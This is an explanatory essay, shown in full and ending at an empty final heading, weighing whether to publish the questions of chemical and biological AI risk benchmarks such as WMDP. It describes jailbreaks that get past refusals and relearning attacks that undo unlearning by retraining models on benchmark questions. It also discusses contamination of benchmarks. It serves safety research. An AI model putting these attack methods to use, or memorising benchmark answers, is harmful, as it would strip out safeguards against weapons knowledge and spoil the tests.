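# Whether to publish the test questions of chemical and biological AI benchmarks

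## What a ChemBio benchmark contains and how much of it can be released

A ChemBio benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that measures what an AI model knows or can do in the parts of chemistry and biology relevant to weapons. AI companies run these benchmarks on new models, usually before release, and publish the scores in a model report (also called a system card or model card). The questions often stay private, so readers outside the company cannot easily judge whether the test was hard, whether it had much to do with weapons, or whether its official answers were right. Publishing the questions would let them check much of this, but it might also give useful material to someone who wants to make a weapon, and later AI models might learn the answers.

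### What the tests are for

Benchmarks are one kind of dangerous-capability evaluation. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues describe two others in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to draw harmful output from a model. Human uplift studies are randomised trials of people working with and without the model. "Uplift" is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with other tools, such as web search. A benchmark tests the model alone, so it gives only indirect evidence about uplift. Pannu and colleagues want developers to test models before deployment, when they can still add safeguards.

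Developers run many of the tests themselves, under their own safety policies and outside commitments such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent evaluators write some of the tests that developers use. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, has built several and also keeps private tests that it runs for developers. Governments also do some testing. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, with chemical and biological capabilities among its priorities. In an October 2024 memorandum, the White House directed the US Department of Defense to advance classified evaluations of biological threats.

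A score affects a release decision through a threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, gives an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60 percent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer commits in advance to treating a model score below 60 percent as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and calls for more testing. Because the test is easier than real laboratory work, a model that fails it would presumably fail at the real work too, and one that passes still might.

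Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers an open-weight model, which anybody can download and the company cannot take back. Beam scored 48.5 percent on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 questions about routine laboratory work. The expert reference was 33 percent, which SecureBio reports as above the median for biologists answering questions matched to their own expertise. The company still rated Beam's biological-weapons risk "Limited". That rating compares Beam with similar open-weight models, and Beam came eighth of thirteen on this test. Reflection AI also cautions that the test measures question answering rather than laboratory work, and it drew on several other tests for its rating. Anyone who wanted to dispute the rating would need to know a good deal about what was in the tests.

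*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that evaluations cannot prove that a model entirely lacks hazardous capabilities, and this applies even to a very good benchmark.

### The parts of a benchmark

"Publishing the benchmark" can mean several things, because a benchmark has parts that its makers can release separately. A harmless invented question makes this easier to see:

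> A student takes a flask of new sugar broth straight from the steriliser, adds baker's yeast, and leaves it on the bench overnight. By morning the broth is still clear and nothing has grown. Yeast from the same packet grew well in a flask of older broth on the same bench. Which of these explanations fit the observations?
>
> A. The yeast was dead before the student used it.
> B. The new broth was hot enough to kill the yeast.
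> C. The bench was too cold for yeast to grow.
> D. The new broth lacked a nutrient that yeast needs.

Suppose that this is one item (a single question or task) in a benchmark of 100, and that the answer key gives B alone.

| Part | In the yeast benchmark | What the same part could give away in a ChemBio benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model: who might cause harm, by what route, and where an AI model would help | A beginner who gets stuck when a batch of yeast fails | In full detail, the outline of a plan |
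| Topic categories | Broth, temperature, contamination, storage | Which steps experts think matter most |
| Items | The question above | A specific problem, sometimes with technical detail in the set-up |
| Answer key or scoring rubric | B | A correct solution that experts have checked |
| Scoring method | One point for selecting exactly the right letters | Usually very little |
| Model answers | "B and D, because..." | Clear working instructions |
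| Scores | Model 70 percent, experts 55 percent | Which models are good at a harmful task |

Two kinds of risk appear throughout the right-hand column. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. His example is a burglar who knows where the householder keeps the money. An attention hazard arises from pointing people towards something they could already have found. For example, a notice urging residents to lock their cellar windows may lead a burglar to try those windows first, even though it teaches him nothing new about them. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, so any hint about which are most promising shortens the search.

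A question without its answer is mostly an attention hazard, because a reader can see that specialists thought the problem worth testing but still has to solve it. The answer key removes that work and lets a person with no training check whether an AI model's advice was any good. For an open-ended task, the key may be a rubric listing every correct step, which is close to a finished set of instructions. Questions can give away information too, since a multiple-choice question contains the right answer among the wrong ones and a long set-up can be informative by itself. Withholding the key also protects less as AI improves, because a reader may be able to get the answers from a public model. Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, described many biology tests as close to saturated, meaning that the best models now get nearly everything right.

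Benchmark makers already split their material along these lines. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) omits the prompt for one of its three tasks, citing attention hazard, though major AI companies refer to all three tasks in their model reports. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical safety, withholds the most harmful model answers and the unredacted high-risk prompts from unrestricted release. Scores can be sensitive too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises in its 2025 brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* against drawing undue attention to models that produce harmful information readily and have weak safeguards.

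### Six levels of disclosure

The release options, from least to most open, are the score only, a description of the categories, a redacted example, a small public subset, controlled access and full publication. The yeast benchmark can be released at any of these levels.

At the lowest level of disclosure, the developer reports only that its model scored 70 percent on a test of yeast handling. That score alone is nearly useless. Adding that experts scored 55 percent would help readers judge the test's difficulty, provided that the developer also explains who the experts were. Readers still couldn't tell whether the questions were relevant or the answers correct.

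Next the developer describes the test, which has 100 questions on broth, temperature, contamination and storage. Each question has four statements, any number of which may be right, and a model gets a point only for choosing exactly the right set. Four statements allow 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible selections (leaving out "none"), so a model picking at random would score about 7 percent, compared with 25 percent on a test with one right answer in four. Luck therefore doesn't explain a score of 70 percent. The categories also give a rough idea of relevance, but readers still have to take correctness on trust. Reflection AI describes the molecular biology test this way and includes the scoring formula. Practice varies between developers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that each contained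 useful details that the others lacked.

A redacted example has the sensitive parts blanked out:

> A student adds [ORGANISM] to a flask of new [MEDIUM], [DETAIL REMOVED], and leaves it on the bench overnight. By morning nothing has grown. [ORGANISM] from the same packet, added to older [MEDIUM] on the same bench, grew well. Which of these explanations fit the observations? [OPTIONS REMOVED]

The example helps the reader see that the question involves comparing two flasks and ruling things out, which is harder than remembering a fact, and that it concerns the kind of failure a beginner would run into. But it omits that the broth came straight from the steriliser, and without that detail nobody can say whether B is a good answer. One example also doesn't show what the other 99 questions are like unless the developer says how typical it is.

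Suppose instead that the developer publishes ten complete items with their answers, including this one. A reader who knows some biology will quickly see that the key is wrong. Either excessive heat or a missing nutrient would explain why the new broth failed when the old broth worked, so D fits as well as B. Because scoring requires an exact match, a model that answered "B and D" got zero for the better answer. The 70 percent might therefore be too low.

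It is hard to tell from ten items how large the underestimate is. If the developer drew them at random and one is faulty, the full set could contain anywhere from one faulty item to about forty, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the developer chose those ten because they were safe to release, even that range is unreliable. In a real ChemBio benchmark, the safest questions may well be the least relevant, so a public subset could mislead readers about what they most want to know.

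Controlled access means that approved people can read the full set under conditions. *BioDisclose* recommends that applicants state their purpose, affiliation and plans for handling the data, and that approved users agree not to pass restricted material on. A yeast specialist with this sort of access could go through all 100 items and report that, say, eight have bad answers. She could also find faults that only show up across many items. For example, "too hot" might be the right answer so often that a model could do well by always choosing it. Some real tests have similar faults. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that simple statistical features such as sequence length are enough to solve some benchmarks built on genetic or protein sequences. People without access have to trust what the specialist chooses to report.

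Full publication lets any reader check every answer, dispute the questions' relevance and run the test on a different model. The drawback, even for a benchmark about yeast, is contamination. The questions and answers spread across the web, enter the training data of later models and inflate those models' scores. A ChemBio benchmark has the added problem that no one can withdraw the questions once they are public.

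Developers can mix these levels, for example by publishing ten questions and giving vetted researchers the rest. The Frontier Model Forum similarly uses three tiers. It puts broad methods and a redacted example question in the public tier, shares fully specified threat models only within trusted networks, and reserves private datasets for the developers, evaluators and security officials who need them.

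### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the argument over which level to choose comes down to three questions of fact.

One consideration is how much the published material would help an attacker beyond what they could already get from textbooks, papers, search engines and AI models. The answer probably differs from item to item. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, suggest asking how much new information would help good and bad actors, and then releasing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. A benchmark that only repackages common knowledge would easily pass this test, but one that collects scattered expertise and adds checked answers might not.

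Another concern is whether the questions still measure anything after publication. This would matter just as much for the yeast benchmark, so it is an argument for secrecy unrelated to weapons. SecureBio keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and compares models' scores on it with their scores on the shared tasks. A model that does much better on the shared tasks has probably seen them before.

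The last question is whether readers can trust results from a test they cannot see. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars as a warning about companies that supply the evidence for their own safety claims. For details too sensitive to publish, they propose an attestation, a statement by an independent body that it has seen the withheld material. In the yeast case, a body that had only received the answer key could truthfully sign such a statement without noticing that answer D was also right.

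## The case for publishing screened questions

Most supporters of publication would withhold some questions. They argue that experts can write questions close enough to dangerous knowledge to be informative but still safe to publish, and that safety research suffers when only a few companies have them. The best-known attempt to publish such questions is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice test on biology, chemistry and computer security. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released it in March 2024 with Scale AI, a data company, and a group of academics and consultants.

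### What private tests leave out

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected to private tests partly because they cover so few routes to harm. A company might test whether its model can guide someone through one way of making a biological weapon. If the model fails, that is reassuring about that route, but an attacker could choose another.

The WMDP paper also objected that outsiders can't use private tests. A university researcher with an idea for making models safer needs a way to find out whether it works. She could write her own questions, but WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop and needed specialists in three fields. Even if she found the money, nobody could compare her results with those of a group that used a different test.

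Li and colleagues most wanted to encourage research on unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Companies mostly rely on training their models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around a refusal with a jailbreak (a prompt crafted to defeat it). Developers can also filter dangerous text out of the training data, but someone can put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new text). They thought unlearning was more promising because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model no longer has, and that the lack of a public benchmark was holding this work back.

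Public tests also let outsiders compare companies. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Apart from the public benchmarks, they rarely found one company's model tested on another company's questions. For example, they considered OpenAI's o4-mini about as capable overall as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but couldn't tell how it would do in Anthropic's own trial of how much a model helps people acquire biological weapons. One company could therefore test a model much less strictly than another would have, without outsiders knowing.

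### How the makers wrote and screened the questions

Sources give two figures for the size of WMDP. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which announced the first version, gives 4,157 questions. The later release has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on computer security. The biology and chemistry questions, which form the ChemBio benchmark, total 1,681, a little under half of the later release. Each question has four options and one right answer, so a model that guesses will score about 25 percent.

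The writers began with threat models. In the biology model, an attacker has an idea, designs, builds and tests an agent, learns from the result and tries again, and finally releases it. The chemistry model runs from obtaining materials to using the weapon. The writers then wrote questions that an attacker might run into along the way. They didn't treat all the stages equally, and on the release of a pandemic agent they added nothing beyond what questions about past attacks already involved. They also left out some areas of biology because they didn't think a public benchmark could safely list them, so some of the screening happened before they wrote any questions.

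Li and colleagues then chose proxy items, which ask about knowledge close to the hazardous knowledge instead of the hazardous knowledge itself. They looked for precursors, neighbours and components. For example, a bakery that wants to know whether an AI model could reproduce its secret loaf, but can't print the recipe in the test, could ask how to keep a sourdough starter alive, which a baker has to know first (a precursor). It could also ask about a similar loaf found in every cookbook (a neighbour), or about a single step, such as getting steam into the oven (a component).

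At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. The screening for danger was separate and had three stages:

1. Experts in each field flagged any question that they thought contained sensitive information, using their own views of the risk. The team dropped flagged questions immediately.
2. Most of the worries concerned biology and chemistry, so two more experts looked at every question in those subjects and decided whether it was sensitive.
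3. Outside lawyers helped the team to check the whole publication against US export controls, including the rules on arms and on goods and information with both civilian and military uses.

This procedure is fairly demanding, and the second stage matters most for biology and chemistry because it doesn't depend on someone happening to notice a problem. But the experts judged questions one at a time, and a collection of harmless questions can still be an attention hazard. Li and colleagues conceded that WMDP might inadvertently serve as a "roadmap for malicious use" and offered the screening as their answer to that risk.

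### Whether the public questions can stand in for the withheld ones

The approach depends on the public questions being a good proxy for knowledge that is too dangerous to publish. Li and colleagues checked this using 122 biology questions that they had removed during writing because the questions contained sensitive information. They kept these private and compared a model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after making the model unlearn the subject.

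Their unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on the model's activations, the numbers that represent a piece of text inside the model as it passes from layer to layer. RMU trains the model to do two things at one chosen layer. When the text is about a hazardous subject, the activations should move towards a fixed random direction and become very large, so that the later layers can make little sense of them. When the text is ordinary, the activations should stay where they were. Training minimises the sum of two averages, taken over all the words (strictly, tokens) in each kind of text:

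> loss = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α × average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over ordinary text

Here h_old and h_new are the activations before and after unlearning, u is the random direction, c sets how large the activations should become, and α sets how much weight to give to keeping activations on ordinary text unchanged. For biology, the hazardous text came from a restricted-access collection of the scientific papers used to write the questions, and the ordinary text came from Wikipedia. RMU never trains on the questions, which are used only to measure the result.

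This comparison used Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023. Unlearning lowered its score on the public biology questions from 63.7 percent to 31.2 percent, not far above guessing. Li and colleagues report similar accuracy on the 122 withheld questions, both before and after unlearning, and conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With only 122 questions, an accuracy of 65 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about ±8.5 points (1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 122) ≈ 0.085). A fall of about thirty points is much too large to be chance, but the comparison could easily fail to detect a difference of several points in difficulty between the withheld and public questions.

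RMU also removes too much knowledge to serve this purpose well. In the first release, which used an earlier version of the method, Zephyr-7B's score on a general virology test fell from 52.4 percent to 22.9 percent, although its college biology score hardly changed. Removing ordinary virology knowledge would lower the score on almost any virology question, whether or not the public items were good proxies. The withheld questions may also have come from some of the papers used in the unlearning. The match before unlearning is better evidence because it avoids both problems, but it is a single comparison on one model.

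A more convincing test would compare twenty or thirty models of different sizes and from different companies to see whether those that do better on the public questions also do better on the withheld ones. Only people who hold the withheld questions can run this test. Because both sets of questions came from the same writing process, a good result would show that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive questions, but not necessarily for laboratory skill.

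### What researchers did with the questions

Publication has clearly helped research on unlearning. WMDP gave the field a shared target, lowering the score on these questions without lowering it on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. RMU came close on Zephyr-7B, where it lowered the biology score by 32 points and the MMLU score by one (58.1 to 57.1 percent). SCRUB, the best of three older methods, only lowered the biology score to 43.8 percent and took nearly seven points off MMLU. Li and colleagues applied unlearning to biology and computer security but not to chemistry, where they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

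Their first checks on whether the knowledge was gone were encouraging. They trained a simple classifier on half the questions to read answers from the model's internal activations, and it did only slightly better than chance on the other half. They also ran an automated jailbreak against a larger model, Yi-34B. The attack succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, though they tried only one prompt from each subject.

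When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on computer-security text, its score on the security questions recovered. They wrote that attackers can trivially reintroduce the knowledge into models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the model). They limited their claim to closed models, which customers reach only through the company's servers, because the company can always carry out the unlearning after any fine-tuning.

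Later researchers used the public questions to measure how serious this weakness is. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes a direct attack in which researchers retrained unlearned models on about a thousand of the WMDP biology questions and tested them on another 255. They tried the attack against several well-known unlearning methods, and it beat every one once they had adjusted the training settings enough.

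*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) illustrates how little retraining it can take to undo unlearning. After unlearning with NPO, a common method, Zephyr-7B answered about 26 percent of the biology questions correctly. Three passes of retraining raised that to 51 percent. In another run, increasing the number of retraining examples to 60 raised it to 63 percent, almost exactly what Li and colleagues had measured for the model before any unlearning. The same paper proposes a new method that kept the score at about 26 percent after the three passes. The method's inventors ran that test themselves and may not have found the best attack on their own work, so publishing the questions would let other people look for a better one.

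Shared questions have also helped to improve the measurements. Researchers often judge the durability of unlearning by how far the score rises after retraining, but this is hard to interpret if one method started from a lower score than another. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares versions of a method at points where they have forgotten equally well, and still finds an advantage for its own technique. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) took results for older methods from the 2024 WMDP paper instead of rerunning them. Its method steers the model's activations while it is running, without changing its weights. This cut the score on the security questions from 43.1 to 26.5 percent and lowered the MMLU score by less than a point.

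Other groups have moved away from trying to remove knowledge from models. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, say that methods which alter a model's weights often suppress behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge. Their system writes readable rules about what to refuse and checks incoming requests against them. It refused more than 93 percent of the questions in each WMDP subject and fewer than 4 percent of those in MMLU. This is useful for a company that controls its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the rules.

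Researchers can develop unlearning methods on harmless material, but they still have to test them on the knowledge the methods are supposed to remove, because methods behave differently from subject to subject. One popular test, TOFU, uses the biographies of invented authors, and Li and colleagues also released unlearning tests based on physics, law and economics. When they made Zephyr-7B unlearn law, its score on the closely related subject of jurisprudence fell from 71.3 to 37.0 percent. When they made it unlearn physics, its mathematics score fell only from 34.6 to 29.2 percent. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* likewise found that the choice of layer mattered more on WMDP than on TOFU.

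Instead of publishing the questions, a trusted body could keep them and run the test for researchers who need only a score. That would have been enough for the original RMU experiment, but awkward for the retraining attacks, in which researchers trained the model directly on the questions, and for the search for leftover knowledge inside the model.

Outside unlearning research, WMDP has become standard in safety reports. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a page in the British government's open library of AI tests, gives a one-line command for running each part of the benchmark on a model. In 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* included a section on it, and Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* listed scores for two Meta models alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Publishing questions also makes it possible for others to correct a benchmark, and readers have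 found faults in some of the public items.

### Whether safe questions test the right thing

The most serious objection to WMDP is that its questions may be safe to publish because they don't test what matters. An attacker can look up facts in a textbook. He is more likely to lack practical skill, such as knowing why an experiment has failed and what to change. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words and usually pick up by doing the work.

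Ho and Berg made this criticism by comparing WMDP with the two other benchmarks that appeared most often in companies' reports. One was LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, which tests whether a model would make a useful assistant in general biology. The other was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers problems in virology experiments. VCT's writers aimed for questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. Ho and Berg judged VCT substantially more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench.

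| Benchmark | What it asks | Ho and Berg's view | Scores in Meta's 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology) | Facts about hazardous subjects | Textbook-like, and often resembles a science quiz | 88 to 90 percent |
| LAB-Bench (ProtocolQA section) | Find the mistake in a laboratory protocol | The mistakes are artificial, and a real attacker could look up the correct protocol | 78 to 94 percent |
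| VCT | Work out what went wrong in a virology experiment | Hard, and aimed at practical knowledge | 47 to 52 percent |

The scores fit their view that WMDP is the easier test. The four models in Meta's table score within two points of each other on WMDP's biology questions, close to the top of the scale, but all four get about half of the VCT questions wrong.

Li and colleagues would dispute part of this. They say their biology questions cover some tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot experiments. They also defend testing knowledge even where equipment and materials are the bigger obstacle, because laboratory automation and outsourcing may shrink that obstacle and some kinds of knowledge help people get round it. But they also say that much of their material on the building stage could easily be found online by a low-skilled person. That was a reason to think the material safe to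 publish, but it is also a reason to doubt that a model's ability to supply it makes much difference.

The main defence of screened questions is to interpret the scores as McCaslin and colleagues do in their troubleshooting example, where a low score is good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge but a high score doesn't prove that it is dangerous. A model that does well on WMDP may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They suggest that a high score should trigger closer examination, such as red-teaming by biosecurity experts. Ho and Berg interpret biological benchmarks in general the same way.

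This answers the charge that WMDP exaggerates the danger, since "The WMDP Benchmark" never claimed that a high score proved anything. But the test is still not much use for judging new models from the leading companies, because the informative result is a low score and those models no longer get low scores. Low scores were uncommon even in 2024, when the small model Zephyr-7B got 64 percent on the biology questions and GPT-4 got about 82 percent. If a high score is supposed to trigger closer examination, every leading model now needs it, and a company could have started with that examination without running WMDP.

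The benchmark remains useful for models that have been through unlearning, since these can still score low. For a closed model, a low score after unlearning is decent evidence that customers can't get the knowledge out. For an open model, the score only describes the model as released, and the retraining experiments show how quickly someone could raise it. Li and colleagues themselves warned that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety after unlearning.

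It is less clear that publication caused the textbook style. Ho and Berg suggest that WMDP's makers wanted a tool for unlearning research rather than a measure of practical laboratory skill. LAB-Bench shows that practical questions can be public if the subject is ordinary biology. Publication is harder when practical questions cover a hazardous subject, as VCT's do. SecureBio does not post VCT's questions openly, and WMDP's reviewers would probably have flagged many of them.

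## The case for keeping the questions secret

Benchmark makers who withhold questions often explain why in a single sentence. The fuller arguments come from an older dispute over whether biologists should publish findings that could help someone make a weapon. These arguments are about what the questions reveal, who gets to release them, and whether anyone can undo a release.

### What the questions give away

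A developer learns little from a question that everyone gets right, so test writers look for questions that experts can answer and most other people can't. The questions they keep tend to be about the points where an untrained person gets stuck. A beginner who saw several questions about new broth in the yeast benchmark would learn that new broth is where batches fail, without losing a batch first.

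Lewis and colleagues explain why hard steps matter by comparing a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece of information is of little use while many others are missing, and the hardest pieces to find carry the most risk because getting one saves the most work. They add that the hardest piece might be tacit knowledge about how to carry out a technique. The more demanding biology benchmarks, such as SecureBio's virology test, try to measure this knowledge.

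But a question can be hard for reasons unrelated to weapons, such as bad wording or an obscure fact. Some steps are hard because an attacker can't get the equipment, and a written question may not cover that. Knowing that a step is hard also doesn't get anyone past it, and an attacker who reached it would find out for himself. A supporter of secrecy would answer that the attacker would find out only after spending time and money, and that a warning lets him prepare.

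The case for secrecy is stronger for a whole set of questions than for a single one, because the set amounts to a list of the hard steps in making a weapon. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, which come from specifics such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea whose details a capable person can work out. Questions without answers mostly reveal ideas, and drawing attention to an idea can do harm even if it is already in print.

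Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, discusses a team that built horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, in the laboratory and published its methods. Specialists already knew this was possible because other groups had assembled much larger genomes. Most people outside the field wouldn't have connected that work with dangerous viruses, but news articles about horsepox made the connection explicit. Esvelt calls the repeated citing of public hazards a tragedy of the commons, in which each citation seems nearly harmless but together they make dangerous details accessible to everyone. He deliberately left the citations out of one paragraph of his own article.

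Supporters of publication reply that textbooks and review articles already describe the difficulties, and in a more useful order than a benchmark does. The strength of this reply depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues reason that people can share easily found information widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers already have it or soon will. But publicising even easily found information can be risky if the likely attackers are many and unskilled, since many of them would never have found it alone. A common worry behind ChemBio benchmarks is that AI will help people with little training, and the reply is weakest for this group. It is stronger if a novice can get the same list of difficulties from an AI model, and researchers have run trials relevant to this question.

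Publishing an answer key gives attackers solutions as well as questions. Lewis and colleagues warn that information is especially hazardous when it can substitute for something an attacker lacks. A checked answer key partly substitutes for an expert adviser. It can also be used to train a model, as the retraining attacks with WMDP's questions showed.

A benchmark maker can answer much of this objection by publishing the questions and keeping the answer key secret. Readers could then judge whether the questions were relevant, and specialists could work out their own answers. But they couldn't find errors in the key, such as the wrong answer to the yeast question.

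### Why one release is enough

Esvelt points out that a single well-meaning scientist can irretrievably release a technological hazard. A benchmark maker can publish a secret question later, but can't make a published one secret again. Lewis and colleagues advise people to consider both how hazardous information is now and how hazardous it may become as techniques get cheaper. They also treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more damage than overestimating it.

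These are good reasons to wait when in doubt, but secrecy can also lead to irreversible mistakes. Suppose a company relies on a faulty private test, concludes that its model is safe, and releases the weights for anyone to download, after which it can't take the model back. If the questions had been public, an outside reader might have caught the fault in time. Whether publishing or secrecy risks the worse mistake depends on the questions and the model.

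*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that when several groups can each decide to publish, harmful releases become likely even if everyone involved is careful and wants what is best for the world. In the paper's model, N people each estimate the value of an action, here publishing a set of questions. The true value is V, which is negative if publication would do more harm than good. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead.

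Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. One person wrongly decides to publish with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one of them does so is

> P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that V is −1, so publication is a bad idea. A single holder of the questions would publish them by mistake about 16 percent of the time. With four holders, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50 percent, and with ten it is about 82 percent. This happens even though no one in the model is biased or reckless, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate instead of the average one. The more holders there are, the further that estimate is likely to be from the truth.

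One of the real examples that Bostrom and colleagues give is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

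They suggest that people who can't consult each other require a higher estimated value before acting. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, each of two people should act only if the estimated value is above 0.54, and each of four only if it's above 1. They also suggest leaving the decision to a shared institution. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), mentions a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information especially prone to misuse and to seek outside advice on publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum's private tier is a step towards a shared rule for AI companies.

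The model fits benchmarks imperfectly because it covers cases in which everyone can take the same action, whereas each benchmark maker holds different questions and can publish only its own. The curse applies where question sets overlap, which may well happen if several teams interview similar experts about similar threat models. It also applies when the members of a team or many evaluators share a set, since any one of them could leak it.

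The reply *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' concession that the historical record doesn't bear out their principle.

 

Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also works in reverse. When any one person can block an action, the person with the most pessimistic estimate decides, so good actions get blocked too often. In WMDP's first screening stage, for example, one expert's flag was enough to remove a question. That may be the right rule for dangerous material, but it let the most cautious reviewer decide what the public could see.

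### Two disputes over what to print

The best-known precedent began in September 2011, when Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his group had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between mammals in the laboratory. H5N1 had killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it didn't spread reliably from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar conclusion through a different experiment.

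The US government had funded the work, and its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed both papers before publication. In December 2011 the board asked for the general conclusions to appear without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In March 2012, after reviewing revised versions, it voted in favor of publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It judged that the revised papers wouldn't immediately enable misuse, and that knowing about particular mutations could help health authorities monitor wild viruses. Both papers then appeared in full.

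Opponents of publication had worried that the genetic sequences would make it much easier for someone to create a dangerous strain. Lewis and colleagues report that all the mutations already existed in wild flu viruses, though no single strain had all of them. Supporters of publication could argue that secrecy was pointless because the individual mutations were already public, while opponents could argue that the combination was new. The same worry applies to test questions that are harmless individually but might be dangerous as a list. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, a 2023 editorial, describes the episode as a crisis for the field and says that the controversy was never resolved.

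The board stepped in after Fouchier had already described his results in public, and the argument over whether to print them drew far more attention to the work. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late attempt at secrecy can publicise the hazard and show bad actors which approaches experts fear. To avoid this, Esvelt proposes that experts review risky projects confidentially before the work starts. Benchmark makers can arrange such a review fairly easily, since they choose their topics before writing any questions.

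In the second case, the researchers themselves decided what to withhold. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, to speak about how people might misuse its technology. While preparing the talk, the company's scientists found that their AI model could propose thousands of toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. They never made any of these. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors described the exercise in a 2022 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

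The commentary withheld details of the method from readers but not from its peer reviewers. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides about the affair, Ekins says that Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission. The team had already censored itself, and the editor and reviewers then removed more details.

In Bostrom's terms, the team published the idea and withheld some of the data. They meant the idea as a warning, and it reached its intended audience. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that they briefed the White House science office. But *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, places the hazard in how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model rather than in the particular molecules. If so, the team published the more hazardous part. Von Csefalvay (2022),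 in *A different shade of grey*, thought the alarm unreasonable because the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. Ekins says that publication led to more discussion of misuse, but he still asks whether the team should have published.

### How a test question differs from a discovery

Both precedents concerned new results, but people who write test questions start from what specialists already know. Publishing a question therefore gives a skilled attacker less than a new finding might, which is probably the best reason not to apply the precedents directly to benchmarks.

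An answer key may contain information that isn't already available to everyone. If the questions were written so that a web search wouldn't answer them, like those in SecureBio's virology test, the key could put in writing things that experts had previously passed on only in the laboratory. The key adds very little for textbook questions, which are common in WMDP.

A test writer can drop a question or use a proxy item, whereas a virologist can't swap an alarming result for a safer one and still report what happened. Publishing a test question also has less direct benefits than publishing the H5N1 mutations, which health authorities could use to monitor wild viruses. It helps defenders mainly by improving tests and the safety research that depends on them, so the case for publication is weaker if the question is truly dangerous and a good proxy exists.

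### What secrecy can cost

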